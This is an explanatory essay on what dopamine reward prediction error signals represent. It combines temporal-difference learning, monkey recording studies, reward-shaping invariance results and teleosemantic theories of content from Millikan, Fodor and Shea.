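# What Reward Prediction Error Signals Represent: The Problem of Indeterminate Content

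## The error signal and the problem of saying what it is about

A reward prediction error measures how far an outcome departed from what a learning system predicted. It is positive when the outcome is better than predicted, negative when it is worse, and zero when it matches the prediction. One version, the temporal difference error, comes from computer science, where programs use it to learn to predict rewards. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that certain midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine fire in a pattern that closely resembles this error.

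Researchers call both the number in the program and the firing in the brain a signal. A signal is about something, but it is hard to say what the error signal is about. Philosophers call a signal's content indeterminate when the facts about the signal fit more than one answer. They have argued over such cases for decades, mostly using much simpler examples than dopamine.

### Reward, return and value

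Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from rewards, treats experience as a chain of states. A state s is the situation at one step, for instance "the light is on", and s′ is the state that comes next. When the system moves from s to s′, it gets a reward r, a number that it treats as the immediate payoff of that step. On most steps r is zero.

The return is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones usually discounted:

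return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away adds only 0.73 to the return. Gershman's textbook chapter *Learning to predict* also interprets γ as the probability that an animal survives to the next step, with a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step.

Value, written V(s), is the system's estimate of the expected return from state s. The system has no direct access to the true expected return, which depends on how the environment works and how the system behaves in it. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) write the estimate with a hat over the V and the true quantity without one. Many writers drop the hat, which makes the two easy to confuse.

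How can a system improve an estimate of something that lies mostly in the future? It could wait until every reward had arrived and then compare, but it would have to remember all that time which of its predictions needed changing. The temporal difference method avoids the wait. The return from now on is simply the reward of this step plus γ times the return from the next state on. True expected returns therefore obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the expected return from s equals the average of r plus γ times the expected return from s′. A system can check its own estimates against this rule after a single step. The amount by which they miss it is the prediction error:

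δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term, V(s), is the old estimate, made before the step. The first two terms together are a better-informed estimate of the same thing, because r has now arrived and the system knows which state it has reached. If the new figure is higher than the old one, δ is positive and the old estimate was too low, so far as this one step shows. The system then corrects it:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

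The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into the correction.

δ can be nonzero even when the system's estimate is correct. Suppose that a light is followed by one drop of juice half the time, at random, and that the system has learned this perfectly, so that V is 0.5. At the moment of the outcome, δ is +0.5 when the juice comes and −0.5 when it does not, so it is zero only on average. δ can also be zero when the estimates are wrong. Because V(s′) is itself an estimate, two neighbouring estimates that are too high by the same amount can yield a δ of zero (when γ is 1). Schultz and colleagues therefore call δ a "surrogate" prediction error. It stands in for a comparison with the true return that the system cannot make.

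Animals appear to learn from errors of this general kind rather than from rewards as such. The classic evidence is an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a light precedes food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the pair as before. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound, even though the sound has preceded food many times. According to the formula, this happens because the light already predicts the food in full, so δ is zero and there is nothing to correct.

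### One cue and one drop of juice

To see how δ behaves, suppose a light comes on and, one step later, a drop of juice arrives with a reward of 1. Let γ be 1, so that delay doesn't reduce the reward's value, and suppose nothing predicts the light. The estimate before the light is zero and stays zero, because the model that Schultz and colleagues use computes estimates by adding up weighted traces that the light sets off, and there are none before it comes on. The estimate is zero again after the juice, when the trial is over, so only V(light) can change.

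On the first trial V(light) is zero too, so the light produces no error and the juice produces δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(light) rises to 0.1. On the second trial the light produces an error of +0.1, because the estimate jumps from 0 to 0.1 when it arrives. The juice produces an error of only +0.9, which raises V(light) to 0.19. V(light) passes 0.9 after 22 pairings and approaches 1. As it rises, the error shifts from the juice to the light, and the two errors on each trial always add up to 1.

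| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ | Firing that Schultz and colleagues recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst just after the juice |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst just after the light |
| Juice after the learned light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change at the juice |
| No juice after the learned light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Drop below the usual rate when the juice was due |

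The top two rows have the same δ for different reasons. When juice arrives without warning, the +1 comes entirely from r. When the learned light comes on, r is zero, and the +1 comes entirely from the rise in the system's own estimate. Anything that receives only δ gets the same input in both cases.

### The recordings from dopamine neurons

The right-hand column of the table is based on experiments, reviewed by Schultz and colleagues, in which researchers recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a reward for touching a lever after a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst of impulses just after the reward. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired the burst after the light instead of after the reward.

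On trials where the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. That was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. Further recordings supported this by showing that the neurons responded to the juice again when it arrived half a second earlier or later than usual, as if it were unexpected.

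Schultz and colleagues compare firing with δ by assuming that a neuron's output is δ plus a steady background rate. A burst then corresponds to a positive δ, a pause to a negative one, and unchanged firing to zero. They also simulated the learning rule with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward of 1 at step 60. Over training, the error moved from the reward to the earlier cue. When they left out the reward partway through training, a large negative error appeared at step 60.

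The match is close, but the four rows leave out some of the neurons' behaviour. The bursts did not differ between kinds of reward, such as a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not set off these bursts. New and attention-catching stimuli did activate the cells, in most cases for only a few presentations, as did some stimuli that merely resembled those paired with reward. Each type of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons.

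The table matches a number to a rate of firing, but this doesn't yet show what the bursts are about. Saying that "the neurons report an error in the prediction of reward" adds a claim about meaning, and that claim needs its own vocabulary.

### Vehicles, contents and functions

*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who glimpses a crumpled sheet of paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The physical state in the person's brain that represents a cat, presumably some pattern of neural activity, is the vehicle. Its content is what it is about, in this case *cat*. The content determines the correctness condition, which is what must be true for the representation to be correct. Here, a cat must be there, and since there is only paper, the state misrepresents.

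Electrodes measure the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical activity that carries its content. A neuroscientist could know which cells fire, how fast and in response to what, and still not know what their firing represents, because that depends on which of those firings count as correct. Nor can the neuroscientist ask a dopamine neuron or a variable in a computer's memory what it represents, as one could ask a person who mistook paper for a cat what they thought they saw.

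A theory that equates content with cause, so that a state represents whatever sets it off, does not rely on the notion of correctness, but it leaves no room for error. Paper set off the cat state, so on this theory paper is part of that state's content and the person made no mistake. By the same reasoning, every apparent error is a correct representation. Most philosophers take the possibility of error to be essential to representation, so the theory fails.

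Many philosophers use biological function to explain how a signal can be wrong. On the most common account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump because only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed. An organ keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, so a diseased pineal gland that produces no melatonin still has the function of producing it. In this sense, a part of the body can be supposed to do something even though no designer intended it. If a signal also has a function, then a signal that occurs when it should not can count as a mistake. Philosophers disagree about how a signal's function determines its content.

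### The frog and its flies

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) made the frog famous. A frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, but it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. To find out what the frog's eye passes on to the brain, Lettvin and colleagues placed the animal in front of the hollow side of a metal hemisphere, moved small objects across the inner surface with a magnet held outside, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve.

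One group of fibres responded to small dark objects with a sharp, curved outline. They did not respond when the room grew lighter or darker, or when the straight edge of a large dark shape passed by. When Lettvin and colleagues moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, the fibre they were recording from stayed silent. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together. The researchers said they were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers".

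Philosophers use a simplified version of the case, in which a cell in the frog's visual system fires when something small, dark and moving passes, and the firing makes the frog shoot its tongue towards that spot. In the wild the thing is usually a fly, which the frog swallows. At least three separate difficulties make it hard to say what the firing represents.

The *distality problem* is the problem of saying which link in a causal chain a signal represents. When a frog catches a fly, light bounces off the fly, a small shadow crosses the retina, a cell fires, the tongue shoots out, and the frog swallows and digests the fly and lives to breed. The firing correlates with all of these events, so it might represent the fly, the shadow on the retina, or something later, such as the movement of the tongue. It seems obvious that human vision represents objects rather than the light they reflect,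 since a person who sees a chair walks over to the chair, but a theory of content has to explain why. When an experimenter casts a fly-shaped shadow directly onto the frog's retina, the firing is correct if it represents the shadow but wrong if it represents a fly in the world.

Choosing one link of the chain still leaves the *specificity problem*. If the firing is about the thing in front of the frog, that thing is a fly, but it is also a small dark moving object and food. These properties usually occur together in a pond, but they classify unusual cases differently. If an experimenter dangles a dark scrap of meat, "small dark moving object" and "food" are true of it, but "fly" is false. Only "small dark moving object" is true of a lead pellet on a thread. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that a frog can be "fooled" by a bit of dangled meat, which assumes that the content is not "food", since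 otherwise the frog that swallows the meat has made no mistake. One could also ask whether "free of disease" belongs in the content, since only disease-free flies did past frogs much good.

The *disjunction problem* arises from joining candidates with "or". A cell that fires at both flies and pellets could mean *fly or pellet*, in which case it is right both times. The problem is worse for a theory on which a signal's content is whatever it correlates with best. Suppose that of every hundred firings, 80 occur with a fly, 15 with a drifting seed and 5 with a passing shadow. "Fly" is then true on 80 occasions, "fly or seed" on 95, and "fly or seed or shadow" on all hundred. In general, the probability of "A or B" given the signal can never be lower than the probability of A alone. On such a theory the longest list is therefore always the best candidate, and once the list includes every cause,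 the signal can no longer be wrong.

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed the frog example hardest, drew a sceptical conclusion from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The cell's function could then be described either way, and a content that depends on how somebody chooses to describe the function is not a fact of nature. The usual reply is that selection works through causes, and two properties can go together without both being causes. This rules out thumping as the heart's function. It is less decisive for the frog, because both properties played a causal role. The frog caught its prey by responding to something small and dark, and it survived because what it caught was nourishing.

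### The same question for δ

All three problems arise for the burst of firing that follows an unexpected drop of juice. A valve opens, the juice touches the monkey's tongue, taste signals travel to the brain, some of them serve as r, the neuron fires, and connections elsewhere in the brain change. The burst could be about any step in this chain. Even if it is about the juice on the tongue, it could represent the juice as a liquid, as sweet, as good for a thirsty animal, or as more than the animal had predicted. The same neurons also fire for apple, for a light the animal has learned about, and, for a while, for things that are merely new. The response to novelty could be a misrepresentation, or the signal's content could be a disjunction that includes novelty, such as "more reward than predicted or something new".

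The error signal also raises a difficulty that the frog does not. The frog's cell depends on what passes before the eye, but δ also depends on V, the learner's own estimate, and when a learned light comes on, it depends only on V. The signal could therefore be about the estimate, as well as the juice or the animal's prospects. Schultz and colleagues describe the firing in more than one way: as an error between the reward received and the predictions of its time and size, as a measure of the "goodness" of events relative to learned predictions, and as an evaluation of the action just performed. These descriptions pick out much the same trials in the simple task with the light and the lever, but they have different correctness conditions.

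In an artificial learner, we can read the formula, and the designers choose what counts as reward. But the formula alone does not determine whether δ is about that reward, about something in the world that the reward was meant to track, or about the program's own estimates. For both the monkey and the program, we need to explain what must be true for a δ of +1 to be correct, and which facts about the system make that the condition for correctness.

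## Four readings of the signal and where they disagree

When a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice and its dopamine neurons fire a burst, the burst might represent the reward, the value of the monkey's situation, a change in what the monkey can expect, or simply the juice. Each reading gives the burst a different correctness condition:

- On the reward reading, a burst is correct if the animal is getting a reward at that moment, so that r is above zero.
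- On the value reading, a burst is correct if the expected return from that moment on is high, counting any reward that is just arriving.
- On the change reading, a burst is correct if the expected return has just risen by the amount that corresponds to the size of the burst. A pause is correct if the expected return has just fallen by the corresponding amount.
- On the state reading, a burst is correct if a particular state of the world obtains, such as this light being on or this juice being on the tongue.

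"Expected" could refer to the animal's own estimate or to the real odds. The two agree once an animal has learned its task well, so both interpretations give the same result in the simple cases.

### The readings in the cue-and-juice cases

Suppose again that a light precedes a drop of juice worth 1, with γ equal to 1, but several steps now pass between them. The table shows which conditions hold at each event. The last two columns are versions of the state reading. "Cue" means a light the animal has learned to connect with juice.

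| Event | Firing | Reward is present | Value is high | Change in expected return | This juice is here | Unpredicted cue or unpredicted juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | Burst | True | True | +1 | True | True |
| Light, after learning | Burst | False | True | +1 | False | True |
| Wait between light and juice | No change | False | True | 0 | False | False |
| Juice after the learned light | No change | True | True | 0 | True | False |
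| No juice after the learned light | Pause | False | False | −1 | False | False |

A reading fits the bursts if its condition is true whenever the neurons burst and false whenever they don't.

The reward reading fails to explain the neurons' response to the learned light, when they burst although no reward has come. Since representations can be wrong, this burst could be a false alarm. But then false alarms would become more common as the monkey learned its task, until they occurred on every trial, while the neurons stopped responding to the reward itself. The signal would be more accurate in an untrained monkey than in a trained one. Another defence is to count the light as a reward, which would make the burst correct. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* takes a step in this direction by describing the cue as having acquired properties of the reward. But the predicted juice is also a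 reward, and it produces no burst.

The value reading does better, because value is high at both bursts, but value also stays high after the cue burst ends. Kakade and Dayan, in *Dopamine*, simulate a trial in steps of 50 milliseconds. After learning, the prediction jumps to 2 units when the cue appears, stays at 2 through the wait, and declines to zero only as the reward arrives. The error is 2 at the cue and zero for the rest of the trial. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, also describe the learned value as a sustained estimate that spans exactly the time between cue and reward. If the burst represented high value, we would expect it to last through the wait.

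This objection assumes that unchanged firing also has content, roughly "value is not high". If only bursts and pauses have content, the wait doesn't count against the value reading. The reading still fails when value falls but stays high. Suppose one cue signals ten drops of juice, and a second cue then signals only eight. Value falls from 10 to 8, δ is −2, and the neurons should pause. Yet 8 is much higher than 1, the value that accompanied a burst when a single drop arrived unexpectedly.

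The change reading matches all five rows, including the pause. It also gives the size of the response a meaning, and experiments support this. *Learning to predict* cites work in which Eshel and colleagues (2015) varied both the size of a reward and whether a cue preceded it. The paper reports that a model that subtracts the expected reward from the actual one fitted the neurons' activity better than models that use division.

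Kakade and Dayan show that the errors over a whole trial also sum to the total reward, if the prediction is zero before and after the trial. For example, when the juice fails to come after the learned light, the errors are 1 at the light and −1 at the time the juice was expected, so they sum to 0.

"This juice is here" and "reward is present" have the same pattern in the example because juice is the only reward. They differ when the reward is a morsel of apple. The neurons burst for apple as they do for juice, and the burst for apple would be wrong if it meant "this juice is here".

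### A list of causes that fits as well

A state reading can name more than one state. "Unpredicted cue or unpredicted juice" is true at both bursts and false everywhere else in the table, so it fits the bursts as well as the change reading does. To cover the pause, one can add that it means "predicted juice has failed to come".

The list has to be longer if it accounts for the sizes of the bursts. A light that precedes juice half the time produces an error of +0.5, and a light that always precedes it produces +1. Both are unpredicted cues, so each needs its own entry with an amount. According to *Learning to predict*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) found that a neuron's response to a reward depended on the rewards of earlier trials, with weights that shrank exponentially for trials further back. The same drop of juice can therefore produce many different responses, and a complete list would need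 an entry with its own amount for each recent history of rewards.

In an experiment by Schultz and Romo (1990), which Kakade and Dayan discuss, a monkey sat in front of two boxes, one that always held food and one that never did. The neurons fired a burst when the door of the food box opened. When the door of the empty box opened, they fired a smaller, shorter burst, then dropped below their usual firing rate for about a tenth of a second. If the burst means "the food door has opened", it is wrong at the empty box.

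Kakade and Dayan explain the burst and dip at the empty box by supposing that the monkey cannot tell at first which door has opened. If the food is worth 2 and the doors are equally likely, the expected return rises from 0 to 1 when a door opens. A moment later it rises to 2 or falls to 0. The errors are therefore +1 then +1 at the food door, and +1 then −1 at the empty one. On the change reading, both the burst and the dip can be correct, given what the monkey could tell at each moment. The model matches the recordings only roughly, since its dip is deeper.

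A defender of the list can add "a door has opened that looks at first like the food door". Since the defender can always add another entry, no recording of this kind can refute the list. If an experimenter trains the monkey with a tone, the list needs an entry for the tone, while the change reading already covers it. This makes the change reading a better summary of why the neurons fire when they do. But a list that includes the tone is true on exactly the same occasions, so a preference for the change reading has to rest on something other than how well it fits the recordings.

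### Change in return and change in value

"Change in value" is a common shorthand for δ, but it can also mean V(s′) − V(s), the new estimate minus the old one. This difference leaves out the reward that has just arrived, so it doesn't match the neurons' response in two rows of the table. When juice comes without warning, value is zero before and after, so the difference is 0, but the neurons burst. When predicted juice arrives, value falls from 1 to 0 because the juice is no longer in the future. The difference is −1, but the neurons don't pause, because the reward of 1 cancels the fall. Kakade and Dayan describe the reward as masking the fall in value.

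Discounting adds a further mismatch. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the animal knows that juice worth 1 is coming. Over the last three states before the juice, the correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Value rises at each step because the juice is getting nearer, but the prediction error stays at zero, since 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.

The factor γ removes the rise because it makes both estimates count the return from the old state s. So on the change reading, a δ of +1 is correct if the expected return, counted from s, has just gone up by 1.

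### The same error from different rewards and values

Even if we accept the change reading, we cannot tell from δ how much of a change comes from reward and how much from value, because many combinations of the two can produce the same errors.

Take any function Φ (the Greek letter phi) that assigns a fixed number to each state. Use it to define a new reward r* and new estimates V*:

r* = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

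V*(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The prediction error of a learner with these rewards and estimates is:

δ* = r* + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

= [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

Each Φ term occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. The proof works for any estimates, accurate or not.

Suppose a learner passes from state A to state B and then to the end of the trial, with γ equal to 1. The first transition gives no reward and the second gives a reward of 1. Partway through learning, V(A) is 0.2 and V(B) is 0.6. Let Φ be 0.5 at B and zero elsewhere. In the third line of the table, Φ is instead 1 at both A and B.

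| Assignment | Reward, A to B | Reward, B to end | V(A) | V(B) | δ, A to B | δ, B to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Φ(B) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With Φ(B) = 0.5, the errors are 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 and 0.5 + 0 − 0.1, both equal to 0.4. This learner gets two half-sized rewards instead of one full reward at the end. In the last line there is no reward, and the errors occur only because the learner's estimates start below zero and are rising.

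More training does not distinguish the three cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, each estimate rises by 0.04, so V(B) becomes 0.64, 0.14 or −0.36. On the next trial, the errors are 0.4 and 0.36 in all three cases.

Every ambiguity of this kind comes from some Φ. If two learners have the same δ on every transition but different estimates V and V*, let Φ be V − V*. Subtracting one error formula from the other shows that their rewards differ by exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So any set of estimates is compatible with the observed errors if the rewards are adjusted to match. The scale is also undetermined, because doubling all rewards and estimates doubles δ, and recordings of firing are not in units of reward.

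Moving from A to B brings no reward in the original assignment, but it does when Φ(B) is 0.5. Value rises by 0.4 in the original and falls by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.1, in the other. Only the change in total expected return is the same under every assignment, at +0.4. This favours the change reading over the reward and value readings, since its condition does not depend on where one draws the line between reward and value. But "return" then means something different under each assignment, because each sums a different set of rewards.

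### What shaping shows about rewards

Computer scientists came to this result through shaping, the practice of adding smaller rewards for progress towards a distant reward that a learner might otherwise take very long to find. Badly chosen additions can distract the learner from its task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) doesn't change which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do this without further knowledge of the environment.

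The extras cancel along the way, so over a run of T steps they add only γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) to the return. If Φ is zero in the final state, only −Φ(first state) remains. The learner cannot choose its first state, so all courses of action gain or lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare Φ to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route.

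This also limits how far one can redescribe a learner's rewards. The assignment with no reward works for the chain because there is only one way to get from A to the end. If all trials begin and end in the same states but only some bring juice, the total reward is 1 on some trials and 0 on others, and no Φ can make both totals zero. Jenner and colleagues prove that shaping can account for a whole reward function only if every course of events from a given starting state brings the same return. The monkeys in the recordings sometimes missed their juice, so shaping cannot account for all of their reward. Their prediction errors constrain how much more reward one trial brought than another, but leave open when it came.

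Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that the ambiguity lasts throughout learning. He compares two learners that estimate the return from each action in each state. One gets shaping rewards, while the other starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) and gets no shaping rewards. If both have the same experiences, their first errors are equal, so their estimates change by equal amounts and every later pair of errors is equal too.

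Behaviour doesn't reveal the difference either, because Φ(s) raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally, and almost all reinforcement learners choose actions by comparing those estimates. Someone who recorded every error and action of such a learner could not tell whether it had received extra rewards or had started with higher expectations.

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they interpret dopamine responses to novelty. Kakade and Dayan report that in cats, a new sound sets off a burst and then a dip below the usual rate, and that this can continue for many trials. They consider two explanations. A *novelty bonus* is a real addition to reward that shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar. A *shaping bonus* adds only a difference in Φ, with Φ set high for new stimuli.

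In the simulations, a novelty bonus that lasts one step causes a burst with no dip, and learning cannot remove the burst because nothing earlier in the trial predicts it. A shaping bonus instead causes both a burst and a dip from the first trial, and ordinary learning gradually cancels both. Good recordings of early trials could therefore help distinguish the two bonuses, although Kakade and Dayan note that the cat data do not clearly show how the dip develops.

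No such recording could distinguish a fixed shaping bonus from a high initial estimate. Kakade and Dayan point out that these are two ways of looking at the same thing. We can say that the cat gets a small reward when a new sound starts and loses it when the novelty passes, or that it has high expectations of anything unfamiliar. Their earlier paper, *Dopamine Bonuses*, argued that extra responses do not harm reward learning if they sum to zero over a trial. This helps explain how dopamine neurons could respond to novelty and still support accurate predictions, but it does not settle whether the response belongs to r or to V.

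### Which observations can identify a reward

If δ is not enough to identify the reward function, other data may reveal more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of data reveal about an unknown reward function. They call a reward *partially identifiable* if several reward functions fit even unlimited data.

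Knowing the total return of each complete trial does not rule out any shaping for which Φ is zero at the starting state. For example, in the chain with Φ(B) = 0.5, the rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total as 0 and 1. Knowing how often an agent picks each action does not rule out shaping either, if the agent picks better actions more often according to a known rule. But comparisons between short stretches of experience can determine the reward for every possible step, because they include comparisons between a single step and nothing at all. This result depends on the strong assumption that the person making the comparisons makes mistakes at a rate that depends in a precise way on how close the two returns are.

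Prediction errors are most closely related to what Skalse and colleagues call the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in the same state. If the agent's values are accurate, the advantage equals the average δ that follows the action. Shaping doesn't change the advantage, so, as with δ, we can't use it to tell apart reward functions that differ only by shaping.

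This ambiguity doesn't matter for many engineering purposes. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the kinds of data they examine are enough to compute the best behaviour in a fixed environment, because the same actions are best under every reward function that fits the data. A program trained on rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 can act just as well as one trained on 0 and 1. The ambiguity does matter for the question of content, because the reward reading depends on whether a reward was present on the way to B, and a program can behave well without that being settled.

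If the errors are known, an independent measurement of either reward or value would be enough to determine the other. According to Skalse and colleagues, knowing the value of each action in each state rules out shaping. Reward could still be moved between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stayed the same, but knowing δ for every outcome rules that out too. If the rewards are known instead, the values can be calculated backwards from the end of the chain. With rewards of 0 and 1 and errors of 0.4 and 0.4, V(B) must be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and V(A) must be 0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

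### A separate reward input

In a program, this measurement is usually easy because the reward is a separate number until the program combines it with the estimates, so an engineer can read or change it. Suppose the engineer sets the reward input to zero for one trial and leaves the estimates alone. The three learners, which had identical errors, now have different ones. The errors become 0.4 and −0.6 in the original chain, and −0.1 and −0.1 with Φ(B) = 0.5. In the chain with no reward, they stay at 0.4 and 0.4.

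Withholding the juice, by contrast, produces the same error in both learners. Without juice, the error on the last step of the original chain is 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. In the chain with Φ(B) = 0.5, the shaping term still applies, so the reward on that step is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the error is −0.5 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.6. The usual omission experiment changes what happens in the world, and shaping leaves the errors the same whatever happens there. To tell the learners apart, an experimenter has to intervene inside the system, between the reward input and the point where it is combined with the value estimates.

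For the brain, this requires finding a pathway that carries r alone. Some models of the circuit include one. *Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations* has one input for the actual reward, from a region of the brainstem, and another for the expected reward, from the nucleus accumbens. But it acknowledges that it is unclear whether the real pathways are divided this way. It cites recordings by Tian and colleagues from neurons in seven brain areas that connect directly to dopamine neurons. Many of these neurons responded to both cues and rewards, so Tian and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons receive mixed signals.

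If most inputs carry both reward and expectation signals, blocking any one of them would remove some of each, so the clean test that works for a program would be hard to carry out. A separate reward signal might still exist further upstream, closer to the tongue.

Experimenters could instead try to measure value. *Learning to predict* describes neurons that respond to a cue for sugar and to the sugar itself. These neurons are in the nucleus accumbens, part of a region that many researchers think estimates value. In the chain, activity at B corresponding to a value of 0.6 would support the original assignment, and activity corresponding to 0.1 would support the one with Φ(B) = 0.5. But to interpret the recording, researchers would have to know which level of firing counts as zero and how much firing corresponds to one unit of reward. They would also need a reason to say that these neurons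 represent value, which is the same kind of question that the dopamine signal raises.

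## How function-based theories assign a content to the signal

A list of the signal's causes can fit the recordings as well as any general description, so a reason to prefer one reading has to come from elsewhere. Teleosemantic theories, which derive content from function, base the choice on what the signal has done for the animals that have it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau start from the mechanism that receives a signal, Karen Neander from the mechanism that produces it, and Nicholas Shea from the task that the whole system performs. Shea has written about the dopamine signal directly. The others developed their rules for cases such as frogs, alarm calls and desires, so applying those rules to dopamine goes beyond what they claimed.

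Every rule can be tested on the same event, in which a light comes on, a monkey presses a lever, and unexpected juice arrives. The monkey's dopamine neurons fire a burst and release dopamine into the striatum, a deep forebrain structure that helps select actions. In the usual model of reward learning, a burst strengthens the connections in the striatum that were active just before it, and a pause in firing weakens those that were active just before the pause. The stronger connections make the monkey more likely to press the lever the next time the light comes on. In terms of the formula, the strength of these connections is the system's estimate of what pressing will bring, and the burst is the δ that corrects that estimate.

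### Millikan: what made the response succeed

Millikan calls the mechanism that receives a signal and acts on it the *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers, the consumers of the signal, dive for cover. Diving helped ancestral beavers only when danger was near, so the slap means that there is danger. In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Millikan considers the past occasions on which the consumer's response helped such consumers survive and spread. The content is whatever the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to help.

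The natural candidate for the consumer of the burst is the machinery in the striatum that strengthens connections in response to it. Ancestral animals benefited when this strengthening led them to repeat the actions that brought the most food and water. What had to be true for a particular strengthening to contribute to that benefit?

Requiring only that a reward be present isn't enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the left lever gives one drop of juice and the right lever gives two. The monkey has pressed the left lever ten times and the right lever four times. The table compares a striatum that adds 0.1 to a connection for every drop with one that adds 0.1 times the prediction error.

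| Lever | Drops per press | Presses so far | Strength if every drop counts | Strength if the error counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

A monkey that chooses the lever with the stronger connection will press the left one if every drop of juice strengthens the connection, and will get half as much juice as it could. It will press the right one if the prediction error adjusts the connection instead. More practice doesn't fix the first method, because the left connection is stronger whenever the monkey has pressed the left lever more than twice as often as the right. When the error adjusts the connections, their strengths approach 1 and 2, the amounts of juice the levers give.

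Strengthening the connections behind a press therefore helped when the press had brought more reward than they already reflected. Applied this way, Millikan's rule favours the change reading. The value reading fails for the same reason as the reward reading, because an action that brings ten drops needs no strengthening if its connections already reflect ten drops. The rule also counts against a state reading such as "this juice is on the tongue". Strengthening helped ancestral animals after figs and water too, so an explanation that mentioned only one kind of juice would leave out most of the cases in which it helped.

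Millikan holds that a signal's content includes only conditions that vary with the signal according to a regular rule. This excludes background conditions, even those the signal needs in order to be useful. For example, no frog has ever benefited from catching anything without oxygen and gravity, but the frog's signal doesn't represent them. Learning from a good outcome similarly depends on the world staying roughly the same, since strengthening would have been useless if fruit trees never bore fruit twice. But a larger burst corresponds to a larger surplus over the estimate and not to a more stable world, so the content is "this was better than estimated", without the addition "and it will go on being so".

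Her rule does not decide between at least two versions of the change reading. In the earlier example, juice follows the light half the time, and the estimate is correctly 0.5. When juice comes, the burst raises the estimate to 0.55, making it less accurate. The burst is correct if it means "this outcome beat the estimate" but wrong if it means "the estimate is too low". Although this one increase did harm, a mechanism that responds to every such outcome keeps its estimates close to the average, which is why it helped. That explanation of past success works with either meaning.

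The burst may also have an imperative content, which none of the four readings covers. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, distinguishes indicative contents, which are correct if the world matches them, from imperative contents, which are satisfied if the world comes to match them. On consumer-based theories, an imperative content is a result that the signal has the function of bringing about through its consumer. A honeybee's dance, for example, has the function of sending other bees to a particular place. By the same reasoning, the burst would have the imperative content "strengthen the connections that were just active", as well as describing the outcome. A drug that stopped the striatum from responding to dopamine would leave the instruction unfulfilled without making the description false.

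### Fodor's objection and the whole causal role

Fodor's objection about properties that always occur together applies to any rule that relies on past selection, for juice as much as for flies. Suppose everything sweet in the forests where monkeys evolved was also rich in energy. Learning from sweet outcomes would then have benefited an animal exactly as much as learning from energy-rich ones. A burst for a calorie-free sweetener is correct if the system's function was to learn where sweet things are, but mistaken if its function was to learn where energy is.

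The usual reply is that a trait's function depends on what selection favoured it *for*, which is a causal question. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that this also excludes an empty candidate such as "something that promotes fitness", which restates that the trait helped instead of explaining how.

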